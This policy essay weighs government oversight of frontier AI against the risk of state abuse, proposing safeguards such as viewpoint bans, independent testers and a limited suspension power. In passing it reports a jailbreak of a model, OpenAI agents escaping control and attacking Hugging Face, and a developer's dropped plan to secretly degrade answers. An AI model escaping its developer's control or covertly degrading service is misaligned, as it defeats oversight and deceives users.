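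A list can miss a new danger. Amodei describes this problem in Anthropic's own safety policy, where fixed requirements could take up 95% of the compliance work while leaving out some of the biggest risks. Letting officials add dangers whenever they like would bring back the vague mandate. As a compromise, officials could add a danger for six months, after which it would drop off the list unless Congress voted to keep it.

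A list also does little to stop an official from using a real danger as a pretext, for example by citing a model's hacking scores when the real objection is that it mocks the president. An express ban on considering viewpoint would give the developer a way to challenge this in court. A ban modeled on American foreign-intelligence law would leave a gap. That law forbids officials to treat an American as a foreign agent "solely" because of protected speech, so they may still count the speech alongside something else. A stronger ban would forbid officials to give viewpoint any weight. Once a developer showed that officials had discussed its opinions, the government would have to prove that it would have acted anyway, as Judge Lin required of the Pentagon. But a company with a truly dangerous model could try to stall by quoting an official's rude post, so this test should apply to the final ruling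 and not to the first few days of an emergency.

Britain and the United States both narrowed the work of their testing institutes in 2025, but through announcements rather than legislation. In February the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The statement said CAISI would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

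Under the statement, the American institute, CAISI, kept one task that concerns speech, which was to look for "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' AI systems. The administration's AI Action Plan then directed it to test Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. In a letter published in August 2026, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on the CCP, asked Lutnick why CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing such findings, and also asked about its leadership (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, had lost the director's job in April after four days, and his successor, Chris Fall, left in July after three months.

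Khanna is a political opponent of the administration and took most of his facts from press reports. He wrote that many people blamed Burns's removal on hostility to Burns's former employer, but their suspicion doesn't prove the motive. Still, replacing two directors and stopping a line of publications required no change in the law. A director would be harder to remove with a fixed term and a rule that the president could dismiss them only for stated cause, though the Supreme Court has become increasingly hostile to such protection.

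A strict ban on considering viewpoint would end CAISI's work on Chinese censorship. The loss would be real but bearable, because university researchers such as Pan and Xu already do the same work. A government that learns to score Chinese models for propaganda could also start scoring American ones.

### Notice, reasons and a way to appeal

Dean Ball, in Hyperdimensional, imagines a United States with a large drug industry and no FDA to regulate it. A company develops a drug that cures a major cancer at one dose and kills at a slightly higher one. The government offers a voluntary safety review, but the company skips it because it has done its own study. A few patients are hospitalized, and the government bans the drug indefinitely without making clear whether it wants a fix for this side effect, a fix for all side effects, or an apology. Within weeks, the country goes from almost no regulation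 to a regime that baffles nearly every expert.

Ball intends this as a description of the June 2026 export order. He doesn't want an "FDA for AI", but he thinks the FDA's statutory grounds, written objections and appeals keep politicians' impulses out of technical decisions. He would leave other questions to politics. For example, Anthropic at first planned to secretly degrade Fable's answers when people used it for advanced AI research, but dropped the idea after an outcry. Ball thinks elected politicians are well placed to decide whether that is fair to customers, but badly placed to judge how serious a jailbreak is, especially when they are short of time and already dislike the company.

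Drug law also lets the health secretary suspend a drug at once if it poses an imminent hazard to public health. The secretary must make that decision personally and offer the company a quick hearing, so a procedure can be both fast and fair. Secretaries have hardly ever used this emergency power. The best-known case is the 1977 suspension of phenformin, a diabetes drug with a sometimes fatal side effect. By contrast, Amodei estimates that a new drug typically takes seven to eight years to pass through the regulatory pipeline. An AI developer may replace its model within months, so an appeal would need a deadline to be of much use.

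Londono at the Cato Institute makes the libertarian case for such rules, writing in October 2026 that guardrails on government are as urgent as guardrails on AI companies. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published after the elections, Londono (2026) expected that members who wanted heavy regulation would have to compromise, because an administration that prefers light regulation could veto any bill. He saw this as a chance to pass modest rules that address the core concerns. But the veto is also an obstacle to the limits he wants on government, because President Trump would have to sign a bill that restricts his own freedom to act.

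A duty to give written reasons helps mainly by creating evidence. *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) describes how government staff cancelled more than 1,400 humanities grants in 2025. They asked ChatGPT whether grant descriptions related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). ChatGPT flagged a whaling museum that wanted to be "inclusive", and a film about a massacre because of its effect on Black civil rights. In May 2026 a federal court held the cancellations unconstitutional, partly because this record made the motive plain. The government tried to distance itself from ChatGPT's answers, but the court pointed out that government staff had chosen the tool and written the question.

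The staff who typed those questions probably didn't expect a judge to read them. Officials who know they must publish their reasons will have lawyers write careful ones. The law should therefore also make officials keep their drafts, messages and AI queries, so a judge can compare the published reasons with what the officials said at the time.

Publishing the orders lets outsiders see whether officials treat two companies differently. The United States currently does this poorly. Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review* reports that a non-profit ethics group has sued for records of what it calls a "secret de facto regulatory regime" for frontier models. A published order can leave out the working details of a jailbreak and still name the company, the type of danger and the legal basis.

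People inside government may see abuses that never lead to an order, such as an examiner asking a model about the president. SB 53 protects employees of AI developers who report catastrophic risks, but it wasn't written for officials who report other officials. Most federal employees can take a complaint of retaliation to an independent board. Staff of the NSA and other intelligence agencies generally can't, and have to rely on inspectors general. An examiner would therefore risk more by speaking up at the NSA than at a civilian agency.

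### Keeping the tester away from the punisher

When one agency both tests AI models and punishes companies, companies have a reason to hide their models' weaknesses from the people best able to find them. American aviation had a similar problem in the 1970s, when pilots were reluctant to report their own mistakes to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which could suspend their licences. Since 1976, pilots have been able to report to NASA, which removes names before sharing the information and has received well over a million reports. The FAA also generally waives penalties for accidental violations that pilots report promptly. Similarly, a body with no power to prosecute could receive reports of AI escapes and jailbreaks, but the scheme should not protect companies that deliberately broke the rules.

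The United States currently mixes these roles. CAISI and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, both belong to the Department of Commerce. Under the department's statement, CAISI is to collaborate regularly with the bureau. A company that lets CAISI test its model therefore shows the model's weaknesses to colleagues of the people who can restrict it. The Pentagon buys AI and has also excluded a supplier as a security risk. Digital Journal's *US court refuses to overturn Pentagon ban on Anthropic* (2026) traces that exclusion to a refused contract demand. A buyer that dislikes a seller's terms can go elsewhere, so it should need an independent agency's agreement before declaring the seller dangerous to others.

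Separation has drawbacks because every agency needs scarce experts and warnings can get lost between agencies. A tester who finds that a model helps make a nerve agent must be able to tell someone who can stop it. The rule can let testers report specified dangers but nothing else they learn about the company.

The "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, is not independent of the White House. It reports directly to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move*. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* reports that its vice chairs include Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's memo against Anthropic, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth is a member. The force isn't a regulator, and its charter reportedly leaves companies mainly responsible for managing risks. But the charter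 also allows the government to extend the force's work beyond 120 days or transfer its functions to an agency, so the temporary task force could shape a permanent body.

There are good arguments for Clayton as AI czar. KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) notes that he calls AI a "national security issue", and foreign spies try to steal model weights. His staff can read secret reports on them that a civilian regulator might never see. He also chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, so he knows how an ordinary regulator works.

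The trouble is that Clayton's agencies also want AI for surveillance, and a company's refusal to help with surveillance was one cause of the Pentagon dispute. They also keep secrets by habit, which makes it hard for a company to find out why it lost an approval. Congress saw a similar danger in 1947, when it created the CIA and denied it police, subpoena and law-enforcement powers. In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects governments to take more control of frontier AI despite libertarian objections, because the security risks are real. He wants security measures that distribute some power instead of leaving it all with intelligence agencies or "capricious political appointees". Under that approach, Clayton could advise on threats while a civilian agency decided what companies must do, under rules that courts could enforce.

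### Testers outside government

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, has proposed moving much of the technical work to private regulators. Under her proposal, called "regulatory markets", elected politicians first set goals, such as how much risk of catastrophe the public will accept. The government then authorises private bodies to work out how to meet those goals, and requires each developer to buy its regulation from one of them. The bodies compete to find better and cheaper tests. The government checks their results and can withdraw authorisation from any that do poor work.

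This arrangement makes it harder for a minister to order a test of a model's politics, because the examiner doesn't work for the minister. It also suits a field where tests quickly go out of date. Hadfield inspired much of Ball's support for independent verification organisations.

The most serious objection is that verifiers would depend for their income on the developers they check. If five developers paid equal fees to one verifier, any of them could cut its income by a fifth by leaving, and competition would reward the most lenient verifier. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, tested a remedy. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues had auditors randomly assigned to some factories and paid from a common fund, while other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely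 to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less. Smoke is much easier to measure than the chance of losing control of an AI system, but random assignment and a common fund would work for either.

California has now written a cautious version of private verification into law, after several changes. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) explains that the bill's first version would have given developers civil immunity for harm from models certified by private bodies that the state's attorney general had chosen. Victims might then have had nobody to sue, and a politician would have controlled access to immunity that developers badly wanted. By January 2026, the bill proposed a state AI standards commission instead, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). The analysis names Fathom, a non-profit that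 promotes independent verification, as the bill's source. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed a version in which the commission would also have written procedures for suspending auditors.

The law that Governor Gavin Newsom approved on September 9 is much milder. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives its title as "Independent verification organizations", which doesn't mention a commission. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, says the framework is voluntary and takes effect on January 1. California's Government Operations Agency will direct it. Verifiers will need suitable expertise, credible methods and independence from the companies they assess, and working groups will help identify safety standards. The office's summary doesn't mention immunity.

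Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, the same day. According to CIO Dive, it creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. Citizen Portal reported that a supporter at a hearing on the bill compared registered auditors to the accountants who check companies' financial statements. The California Chamber of Commerce answered that AI auditing still lacks objective standards, so a registry could make poor auditors look respectable. The Chamber represents businesses that might have to pay for audits, but its objection is sound, because AI auditors have no equivalent of the long-established rules accountants use to check a balance sheet.

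Officials will find little to abuse in SB 813, because no developer needs a verifier's approval. For the same reason, it will do little to stop a reckless developer. If insurers, courts or government buyers came to expect verification, the bill could become easier to abuse and also more effective at stopping reckless developers.

Unlike government examiners, private verifiers aren't bound by the First Amendment, and public-records laws usually don't cover their files. A verifier could withhold approval until a model refused to discuss some contested subject, and users would have no constitutional claim unless officials had pushed for the restriction. A law that authorises verifiers should therefore limit them to the same short list of dangers as officials and require them to publish their criteria.

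### Limits on what the state may do with AI

The safeguards discussed so far protect AI companies and their users from regulators. Amodei also wants rules for governments' own use of AI, because AI could let them act without the cooperation of large numbers of people. For example, a ruler who worries that some soldiers would refuse to fire on a crowd might be able to use a fleet of fully autonomous drones instead.

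He would ban fully autonomous weapons inside the United States, including in policing. Abroad, he would make them subject to courts, legislation and senior human commanders. A judge or legal panel could have an "off switch", or developers could train the weapons to seek out and respond to legitimate authority. He would also stop agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a warrant to collect. The House passed a bill on this in April 2024, by 219 votes to 199, but the Senate never voted on it.

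He also proposes that anyone facing legal or regulatory action by the government have a right to AI at least as capable as the AI that officials use against them. This could help a small business whose lawyer faces an agency with a far better model. The right would be hard to apply to classified models, and someone would have to pay for the access.

Training AI systems to refuse unlawful orders would go further than any of these. An agency might ask a model to list everyone who attended a protest and search their messages, and the model would decline unless the agency produced a warrant. This would restore some of the protection that reluctant clerks and soldiers provide. But a model may not be able to tell a real warrant from a forged one, and if it refused a lawful order by mistake, it could leave soldiers undefended.

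The Pentagon objected that such refusals hand power to companies. If a developer decides which orders its model will refuse, an unelected executive can veto an elected government's decisions, including lawful ones. Amodei partly accepts this concern. He writes that AI may become too capable to entrust fully to either governments or companies, and he wants AI companies to have more internal checks than private firms usually do. But he runs one of those companies, Anthropic, and the internal trust that oversees it isn't accountable to voters.

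The best safeguard would be for Congress to decide which tasks AI models must refuse. It could require every model the government uses to decline a few plainly unlawful tasks, such as searching Americans' messages without legal authority, and have independent testers check that the models comply. Companies would then follow a public rule instead of their own policy. A statute would also last longer than a contract. In *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*, Ball told Mounk that Anthropic's limits on surveillance and weapons dated from a June 2024 agreement, and that Trump's officials had accepted essentially the same limits in July 2025. A few months later, another official decided the limits were too onerous.

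### Rival models and other defences

Even a well-designed rule can fail, so it helps if users have other models to turn to. Ball and Hackemann argue that no single model will ever be perfectly neutral, and that people need a choice of models much as they need a choice of newspapers. They also want standard tests for suppressed information and political bias that researchers can run without a developer's help. These tests would cover many countries and political differences beyond left and right. Researchers could use them to detect when one model suddenly stopped discussing a scandal that its rivals still discussed, even if no official had left a written order.

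Open-weight models are a stronger protection than competition between developers, because rival developers may still depend on the same officials, while nobody can recall an open model. Dean Ball told Wiblin that he entered the field partly to defend open models, which spread power that might otherwise belong to a few enormous companies. He also admitted that open models might turn out to be "actually terrible". Safety regulators can't switch off copies that are beyond a censor's reach.

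Better defences against attacks would reduce the need for government powers over AI models. AI as Normal Technology's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues for investing in society's resilience to attacks instead of restricting what companies may release. Ball's example is a rule that companies making DNA to order must check their customers and screen each sequence for dangerous viruses. If the rule covers only sequences longer than 50 units, an attacker can avoid screening by ordering pieces of 49 and joining them. Ball would add other defences, such as monitoring for outbreaks, and accept that each is imperfect.

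Three defences that each stopped 95% of attempts would let through one in 8,000 if they were independent, but real defences aren't, since someone clever enough to get round the first may also get round the second. AI as Normal Technology concedes that governments have been reluctant to pay for resilience, and warns that they may therefore take more onerous and less effective measures.

### A six-clause power to suspend a model

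Some emergencies will still call for a way to stop a model quickly. According to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*, members of both parties responded to the Hugging Face attack with a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems it deems capable of causing "catastrophic harm". The bill's effect would depend heavily on how it defined those words. If capability alone were enough, the bill could cover most frontier models that are good at hacking, and officials would have to choose which of them to shut down.

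A more limited power might read as follows:

1. The commerce secretary may suspend a model only if it is acting outside its developer's control, or if it gives people much more help than other available models and published sources do with a weapon that could kill more than 50 people or an attack on essential services. The secretary may not consider any opinion that the model or its developer has expressed.
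2. A testing body outside the secretary's control, which does not buy AI, gather intelligence or prosecute, must first confirm the danger in writing. It has 24 hours, or six if lives are at immediate risk. The secretary must then sign the order personally.
3. The developer must receive the reasons and evidence, and have 24 hours to reply or fix the problem. If lives are at immediate risk, the secretary may act first and hear the developer within a day.
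4. The order must use the narrowest measure that removes the danger, and say what the developer has to do to end it.
5. The order lapses after seven days unless the government proves the danger to a federal judge, who may extend it for up to 30 days at a time.
6. The secretary must publish each order within a day, leaving out only details that would help an attacker. Officials may not use export controls, purchasing rules or any other power to cut off public access to a model because of these dangers. The law expires after three years.

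The seven-day limit, the judge's role and the government's burden of proof follow the conditions in *Freedman*. The expiry date would give Congress a regular chance to bargain over the power. The table shows how the draft would apply to the order that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

| What happened in June 2026 | Clause | Probable change |
|---|---|---|
| Officials learned of a jailbreak and judged it serious | 1 and 2 | Outside testers would have tried it on Fable 5 and on rival models |
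| Officials pressed Anthropic to withdraw the model | 3 | Anthropic would have had the evidence and a day to respond |
| Commerce cited an export rule about military-intelligence users | 6 | That legal route would have been closed |
| The order covered nearly all foreigners, so Anthropic shut off everyone | 4 | A stricter hacking filter, with other uses continuing |
| The letter stayed confidential until Bloomberg published it four days later | 6 | Publication within a day |
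| The restriction lasted 18 days without a court ruling | 5 | A judge's approval, or an end after seven days |

Clauses 1 and 2 might have prevented the order. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* reports that Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to describe security weaknesses in websites. Katie Moussouris, who runs a cybersecurity firm, thought this information was far more useful to defenders than to attackers. Anthropic said other models had the same weaknesses. The secretary could not have acted if the testers had agreed, and the public would have had more reason to trust the order if they had found something worse.

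Without clause 6, the other five would have changed nothing, because Commerce could have ignored the new law and sent the same export letter. Clause 6 is also the hardest to write, because the government still needs export controls to stop a company from sending model weights to a hostile army, and officials could describe an ordinary shutdown as a way to prevent such a transfer. A judge would have to consider an order's effect on the public as well as its stated purpose.

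In an ordinary case, the draft would delay a suspension by up to 48 hours, with a day for the testers and a day for the developer. In an emergency, the delay would be at most six hours. The list of dangers, the publication rule and the expiry date add no time, and the judge is involved only after the order takes effect. There should be time to choose a narrower measure during the day allowed for the developer's reply. Requiring a judge's approval beforehand would protect companies better, but could easily add another day. Britain's surveillance law makes a similar compromise for urgent warrants.

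A six-hour delay could matter if an AI agent were spreading from one computer to another, but the developer can switch off its own computers without an order. A separate rule could require it to do so as soon as it noticed an escape. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents were already attacking Hugging Face several days before the company began shutting its tests down. Slow detection caused a much longer delay there than this procedure would have.

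The draft can't recall open weights that people have already downloaded or stop an official from calling a developer to suggest that a model treat the president more favorably. Free-speech groups have proposed that officials publish a log of their requests to social media companies about content, and the same duty could cover requests to AI developers. An official could leave a call out of the log, but a developer or whistleblower who revealed it could then show that the official broke the rule, which is easier than proving that the official made a threat.

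## How should the risk of AI harm be weighed against the risk of state abuse?

Safeguards reduce the risk of abuse but don't remove it, so a legislature still has to decide how much of that risk to accept in return for protection against dangerous AI. Lawyers and philosophers debated a similar trade-off after September 11, 2001, when governments asked people to give up some liberty for protection against terrorism.

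### The case for trading liberty for security

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, two American law professors, defended trading liberty for security in their book *Terror in the Balance* (2007). They used an idea from economics called the Pareto frontier. If every possible policy is plotted on a graph by how much security and how much liberty it provides, the frontier is the outer edge, where a government can't get more of one without losing some of the other. Posner and Vermeule think a rational, well-functioning government is already on that edge when an emergency begins. In their view, extra security becomes more valuable as the danger grows, so the government gives up some liberty to get it, then moves back toward liberty when the danger passes.

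Opinio Juris' *Online Symposium* (2007) describes the view that courts should nearly always let the government act in an emergency, provided it has any rational basis for what it does. It quotes passages arguing that judges know less than officials about security and should "get out of the government's way". On this view, fear can distort officials' decisions, but it can also overcome inertia, and judges panic too.

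Posner and Vermeule also doubt that emergencies work like a ratchet, with each one leaving the government more powerful than before. In their earlier article, *Accommodating Emergencies*, they ask what mechanism would let power rise and then stop it from falling. They think technology and population changes explain the long growth of presidential power better than emergencies do, and point out that individual rights may have grown as well.

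The history of surveillance gives Posner and Vermeule some support, since British police lost the power to search people without suspicion and the NSA lost the power to collect phone records in bulk. But the first change followed a court judgment and the second followed a leak, not a decision by officials that the danger had passed. Liberty therefore returned partly through the kind of judicial review that Posner and Vermeule want to limit.

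AI oversight could also give a state tools for abuse that it currently lacks. Most of the cost of a monitoring system is in building it, so a government that had put location and licence checks into every advanced chip would save little by switching them off, and a later government could repurpose them cheaply.

The argument for deference is weaker when the worry is abuse. It applies to a well-functioning government, defined as one that makes no systematic mistakes, serves the whole population, and is as willing to restore liberty as to restrict it. A government that uses safety powers against its critics doesn't meet that definition. Judges may well be worse than officials at deciding how dangerous a jailbreak is, but they don't need to understand hacking to see that officials gave a company no reasons or punished it for a speech. Delaying review doesn't solve the problem either. Sagar (2009),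 in *Who Holds the Balance?*, warns that the executive's control over secrets can prevent people from checking its decisions even afterwards.

### Waldron's objections to balancing

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron thinks that talk of balancing liberty against security has a "treacherous logic". In *Torture, Terror, and Trade-Offs* (2010), he first considers a driver who wears a seatbelt, giving up a little freedom for a little safety. The same person bears the loss and gets the benefit. Airport screening is much the same. But suppose a passenger sees some Muslim men praying before a flight and makes a fuss until the airline removes them. The men lose their liberty, and any extra security goes to other people.

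Scanning everyone's chatbot conversations, like airport screening, takes some privacy from every user and might make every user safer. But the false alarms fall on a few people, such as novelists, toxicology students and people who tell a chatbot about violent thoughts because they want help. If the system passes names to the police, those users bear a much heavier burden than everyone else. Requiring large companies to report their biggest training runs also burdens only a few, but those companies have the money to comply and can defend themselves.

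As Meisels (2005) summarises his view in *How Terrorism Upsets Liberty*, Waldron also holds that a restriction must make people substantially safer, and that calming an angry public is not enough. A rule that stopped the leading chatbots from discussing viruses would fail this test if anyone could get the same answers from an open-weight model.

Waldron's deepest objection is that rights exist to limit what a majority may take from a few people, so they shouldn't be traded off like other interests. He thinks a very great increase in danger may justify rethinking some rights, though not the ban on torture. Defenders of oversight can reply that the possible victims of an engineered pandemic have rights too. Waldron accepts that security can be a right, but he wants a much more careful argument than a general appeal to balance.

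Meisels thinks liberty and security don't need to be balanced, because people form states for protection and can't enjoy liberty without it. That is true of protection against violent death, but governments use the word "security" for much more. Waldron's *Safety and Security* criticizes people who discuss the trade-off for almost never defining security, though they define liberty carefully. In AI policy, the word can mean preventing a pandemic, protecting model weights from thieves or staying ahead of China. Someone might let a company scan their conversations to prevent a pandemic but not for the other two purposes.

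### Policies that could improve both

A government can improve a badly designed policy to gain security without losing liberty, or the reverse. Vermeule (2014), in *Security and Liberty*, says this is consistent with the trade-off thesis, which requires a sacrifice only once policy has reached the frontier, where no such improvements remain. He is right, but this makes the thesis less useful, because a legislature can't tell from it whether its own policy has reached the frontier.

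Posner and Vermeule assume that advanced democracies rarely overlook such improvements. *The Unbalanced Imagery of Anti-Terrorism Policy* (Macdonald, 2009) gives examples of governments that did. As many as nine million shipping containers entered the United States in 2004, and inspectors did not check 95% of them. Checking more would have cost money but hardly reduced anyone's liberty.

Britain, meanwhile, was detaining foreign terrorism suspects without trial. Its highest court ruled against this in December 2004, partly because the government did not detain British suspects in the same way. If it could manage the danger from British suspects without detaining them, it could presumably do the same with foreigners. But Parliament then replaced detention with "control orders" that could restrict citizens as well.

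AI policy is so new that it probably contains many such mistakes. The June 2026 export order against Anthropic was probably one, since a stricter hacking filter could have dealt with the reported jailbreak without cutting off every user. Better protection of model weights against theft would also improve safety without restricting speech.

### A calculation with invented numbers

Once a government has made the free improvements, it has to compare what remains. Oversight is worth having if

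*the fall in the probability of catastrophe × the loss from a catastrophe*

is greater than

*the rise in the probability of serious abuse × the loss from that abuse, plus other costs*.

The numbers below are invented. Suppose that over ten years a catastrophe would do 1,000 units of harm and serious abuse of oversight would do 200. Oversight also imposes other burdens, including paperwork and delays to useful models. Safeguards make abuse less likely, but they add to these burdens and sometimes delay a necessary order.

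| | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the probability of catastrophe | 1 percentage point | 0.9 points |
| Benefit | 10 | 9 |
| Rise in the probability of abuse | 6 points | 2 points |
| Cost of abuse | 12 | 4 |
| Other costs | 1 | 2 |
| Net result | −3 | +3 |

The safeguards turn a bad policy into a good one, even though they make it slightly worse at preventing catastrophe. But the net benefit is small enough that if the safeguards work less well than expected and the probability of abuse rises by 4 points, the result falls to −1.

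The estimate of how much oversight lowers the probability of catastrophe matters just as much. With safeguards, oversight breaks even at a reduction of 0.6 points. Suppose experts think the true reduction is equally likely to be 0.3 or 1.5 points. The average is still 0.9, so the policy looks worthwhile, but there is an even chance that it does more harm than good. The net result is −3 if the reduction is 0.3 points and +9 if it is 1.5.

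A trial period would raise the expected result from +3 to almost +4.5 if the legislature could quickly find out which figure was right and repeal a policy that didn't work. That is a good reason for an expiry date, but only if lawmakers can measure whether the policy works and undo the harm it has done.

Even a small change in the probability of a permanent loss can outweigh everything else in the calculation. Suppose that lasting dictatorship and human extinction would each do 10,000 units of harm. If oversight raised the probability of lasting dictatorship by 0.1 percentage points, it would add 10 units of expected harm, and the result would fall from +3 to −7. If it also lowered the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the result would return to +3. Nobody can estimate such small probabilities reliably, so people who agree about everything else can reach opposite conclusions.

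The calculation also adds up losses regardless of who suffers them, which is what Waldron objects to. One partial remedy is to rule out some acts before calculating. Punishing a company for its political opinions would be an obvious candidate, since it doesn't make a dangerous model safer.

### Could strong controls make authoritarian rule permanent?

In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), written for a book that also covers nuclear war and biological weapons, the economist Bryan Caplan treats totalitarian government as a global catastrophe in its own right. On Econlib (2008), he repeated his estimate of a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within a thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. He warned that people who want a world government to prevent catastrophes could be helping to bring about something worse.

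In a 2005 Econlib post, Caplan wrote that the best thing about the main totalitarian regimes is that they did not last very long. Soviet repression eased after Stalin died, and China began to change after Mao's death. Both countries also had freer and richer rivals that their citizens could learn about. A worldwide regime would have no such rivals. AI could also help a regime outlast its founder by watching citizens and enforcing orders in place of people, who die and can lose faith in the cause.

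Critics of worldwide controls on AI chips see them as a possible route to such a regime. People use AI chips for an enormous range of work, so strict controls on who may use them, and for what, would reach into much of the economy and give great power to whoever ran the controls. The danger is greater if a country sets them up while its democracy is already weakening. Supporters often compare the chips to uranium, which governments already monitor, but uranium has far fewer uses. Apart from bombs, its main use is generating electricity, and inspectors can monitor power stations without monitoring the people who use the electricity.

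An authoritarian world might not be safer. According to Bayesian Investor's review of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the book's chapter on totalitarianism claims that such regimes are less likely to foresee disasters, but in some ways better equipped to deal with the ones they take seriously. The Soviet Union, for example, hid known reactor flaws from the operators of the Chernobyl plant.

The main reply is that this argument applies to only a few forms of oversight. It is a serious objection to MIRI's draft treaty, which would monitor even small clusters of AI chips. It has little force against SB 53, because requiring companies to publish safety plans does not give a government the means to set up a dictatorship. The treaty would also involve rival powers such as the United States and China, which might stop each other from misusing it, at least while they remained rivals.

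Caplan says his 5% involves a lot of guesswork. Spread evenly over a thousand years, it comes to about 0.05 percentage points a decade. The rise of 0.1 points in the calculation above would mean that oversight had tripled the average risk for a decade. That seems far too high for a reporting law, but not absurd for a system that could switch off any large computer in the world.

Lasting dictatorship could also arise without any safety controls, if one government or company got far ahead and used its AI to take power. In that case, limits on dangerous models might protect liberty. Even Nick Bostrom's case for watching everyone depends on how likely his vulnerable-world hypothesis is to be true, as he says in a passage quoted in the discussion of *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*. A small chance of an unstoppable weapon is therefore a weak reason for such a system.

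### Could the absence of law bring harsher powers?

A common argument for legislating now is that a disaster would lead to much worse laws. President Bush signed the Patriot Act six weeks after the September 11 attacks, and few members of Congress had time to read it closely. A law written before an AI disaster could set limits while people are still calm.

Some evidence suggests that legislators limit the powers they grant governments even when they are frightened. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Vermeule on Emergency Lawmaking*, Vermeule examined three statutes passed within a year of an attack and found that legislators had narrowed all three. In September 2001, Congress refused to authorise force against terrorism in general and limited it to those behind the attacks and anyone who sheltered them. It also put expiry dates on parts of the Patriot Act. After the London bombings of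 2005, Tony Blair's government wanted to let police hold terrorism suspects for 90 days without charge, but Parliament allowed 28.

But 28 days was twice the previous limit, and presidents later used the 2001 authorisation against groups that did not exist when Congress passed it. Legislators may refuse part of an executive's request and still grant far more than they would have considered a year earlier.

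Preventing an AI disaster also prevents any state abuse it would have provoked, and this second benefit is proportionally larger for moderate disasters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that any major AI disaster has a 30% chance of leading to serious abuse, which does 200 units of harm. The expected harm from abuse is then 60 units. That adds only 6% to the harm of a catastrophe that does 1,000 units, but it is six times the direct harm of an attack that kills a few hundred people, which might do 10 units. Preventing moderate attacks could therefore be one of the best ways to protect civil liberties.

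Officials may act before a disaster happens, as they did with the export order against Anthropic. Hyperdimensional reports that less than two months before the order, David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, had praised OpenAI for widely releasing a model that he considered about as capable as Anthropic's Mythos. A company that relied on such statements could not have predicted the order. Dean Ball wants Congress to pass a law that limits both the industry and the government, and he expects more chaotic decisions without one.

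A statute doesn't guarantee that officials will stay within it. In 1978 Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which was supposed to be the only way to wiretap people in the United States for foreign intelligence. After September 11, President Bush secretly authorised the NSA to intercept some of these people's international communications without the court orders the Act required. Newspapers revealed this in 2005, and in 2008 Congress legalised much of the practice. An AI law could fail in the same way. It could even give officials a ready-made list of companies and a trained staff, and they could still use their existing powers.

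Still, the 1978 Act gave critics a clear rule to accuse the president of breaking, and it led some Justice Department lawyers to resist the programme. An AI law that also closed the alternative routes would do more good.

Companies can also censor and spy without help from the state. Mounk sees no good answer to who should control the most powerful AI. A president can destroy much of the world with nuclear weapons but can't use them to monitor citizens or manipulate public opinion, whereas AI might be useful for both. Private owners would have the same tools without having to win an election.

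Byrne thinks history shows that the state is probably the worst custodian of such technology. He is right that governments can oppress people much more easily than companies can, because governments can imprison them. He suggests that one could as easily argue for forcing Anthropic to publish its model weights, so that everyone could defend themselves with the same AI. That would weaken the company's control over users, but it would also give the model to attackers.

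### Does having no AI law protect liberty?

The absence of a law protects people only if the government can't get the same result another way. With AI, governments can work around the lack of some legal powers much more easily than others.

Disclosure rules are the easiest case. Officials can already ask AI companies for information in private, and a company that depends on their goodwill will often provide it. A law that makes companies publish their safety plans gives the same facts to journalists, rivals and voters, who can use them to challenge an official's claim that a model is dangerous. Such a law poses very little risk to speech, provided that the published plans leave out users' conversations and the company's political views.

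AI testing already takes place in the United States under an executive order whose detailed rules are secret, with no law written for it. A statute that limited the tests to specific dangers and made the rules public would be better for liberty, and probably for safety too, since more companies might cooperate.

Byrne fears that outside evaluators would become censors. He compares them to the Global Alliance for Responsible Media, an advertising industry group that disbanded in 2024. According to the House Judiciary Committee, the group had pressured Twitter over its moderation. He also rejects the comparison with bank supervision, because speech is a constitutional right and accounting fraud isn't. His objection is a good reason not to let evaluators judge a model's opinions, but it is much weaker when they check whether an AI agent can escape from a test computer. Unlike the advertisers'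 group, evaluators also don't control anyone's revenue.

Licensing is harder to judge because the answer depends on how many companies already need unofficial permission. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a licensing law with good safeguards would expose six companies to a 2% chance each of political interference every year, or an average of 0.12 cases a year. If officials would otherwise target one disfavoured company, with a 10% chance of interference, the average without a law is slightly lower, at 0.10. If they would target two, it is 0.20, and the law protects companies better. Ball thinks every frontier developer already needs unofficial permission. If only Anthropic does, a licensing law would extend that requirement to every other developer, and only the extra safety could justify it.

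Having no legal mandate protects people most when it comes to user monitoring. AI companies already scan conversations, but they choose what to look for and can compete by offering more privacy. A legal duty to search would remove that choice and give officials a list of forbidden subjects that they could expand. The open-ended harm to innocent users is also hard to justify while attackers can switch to open-weight models.

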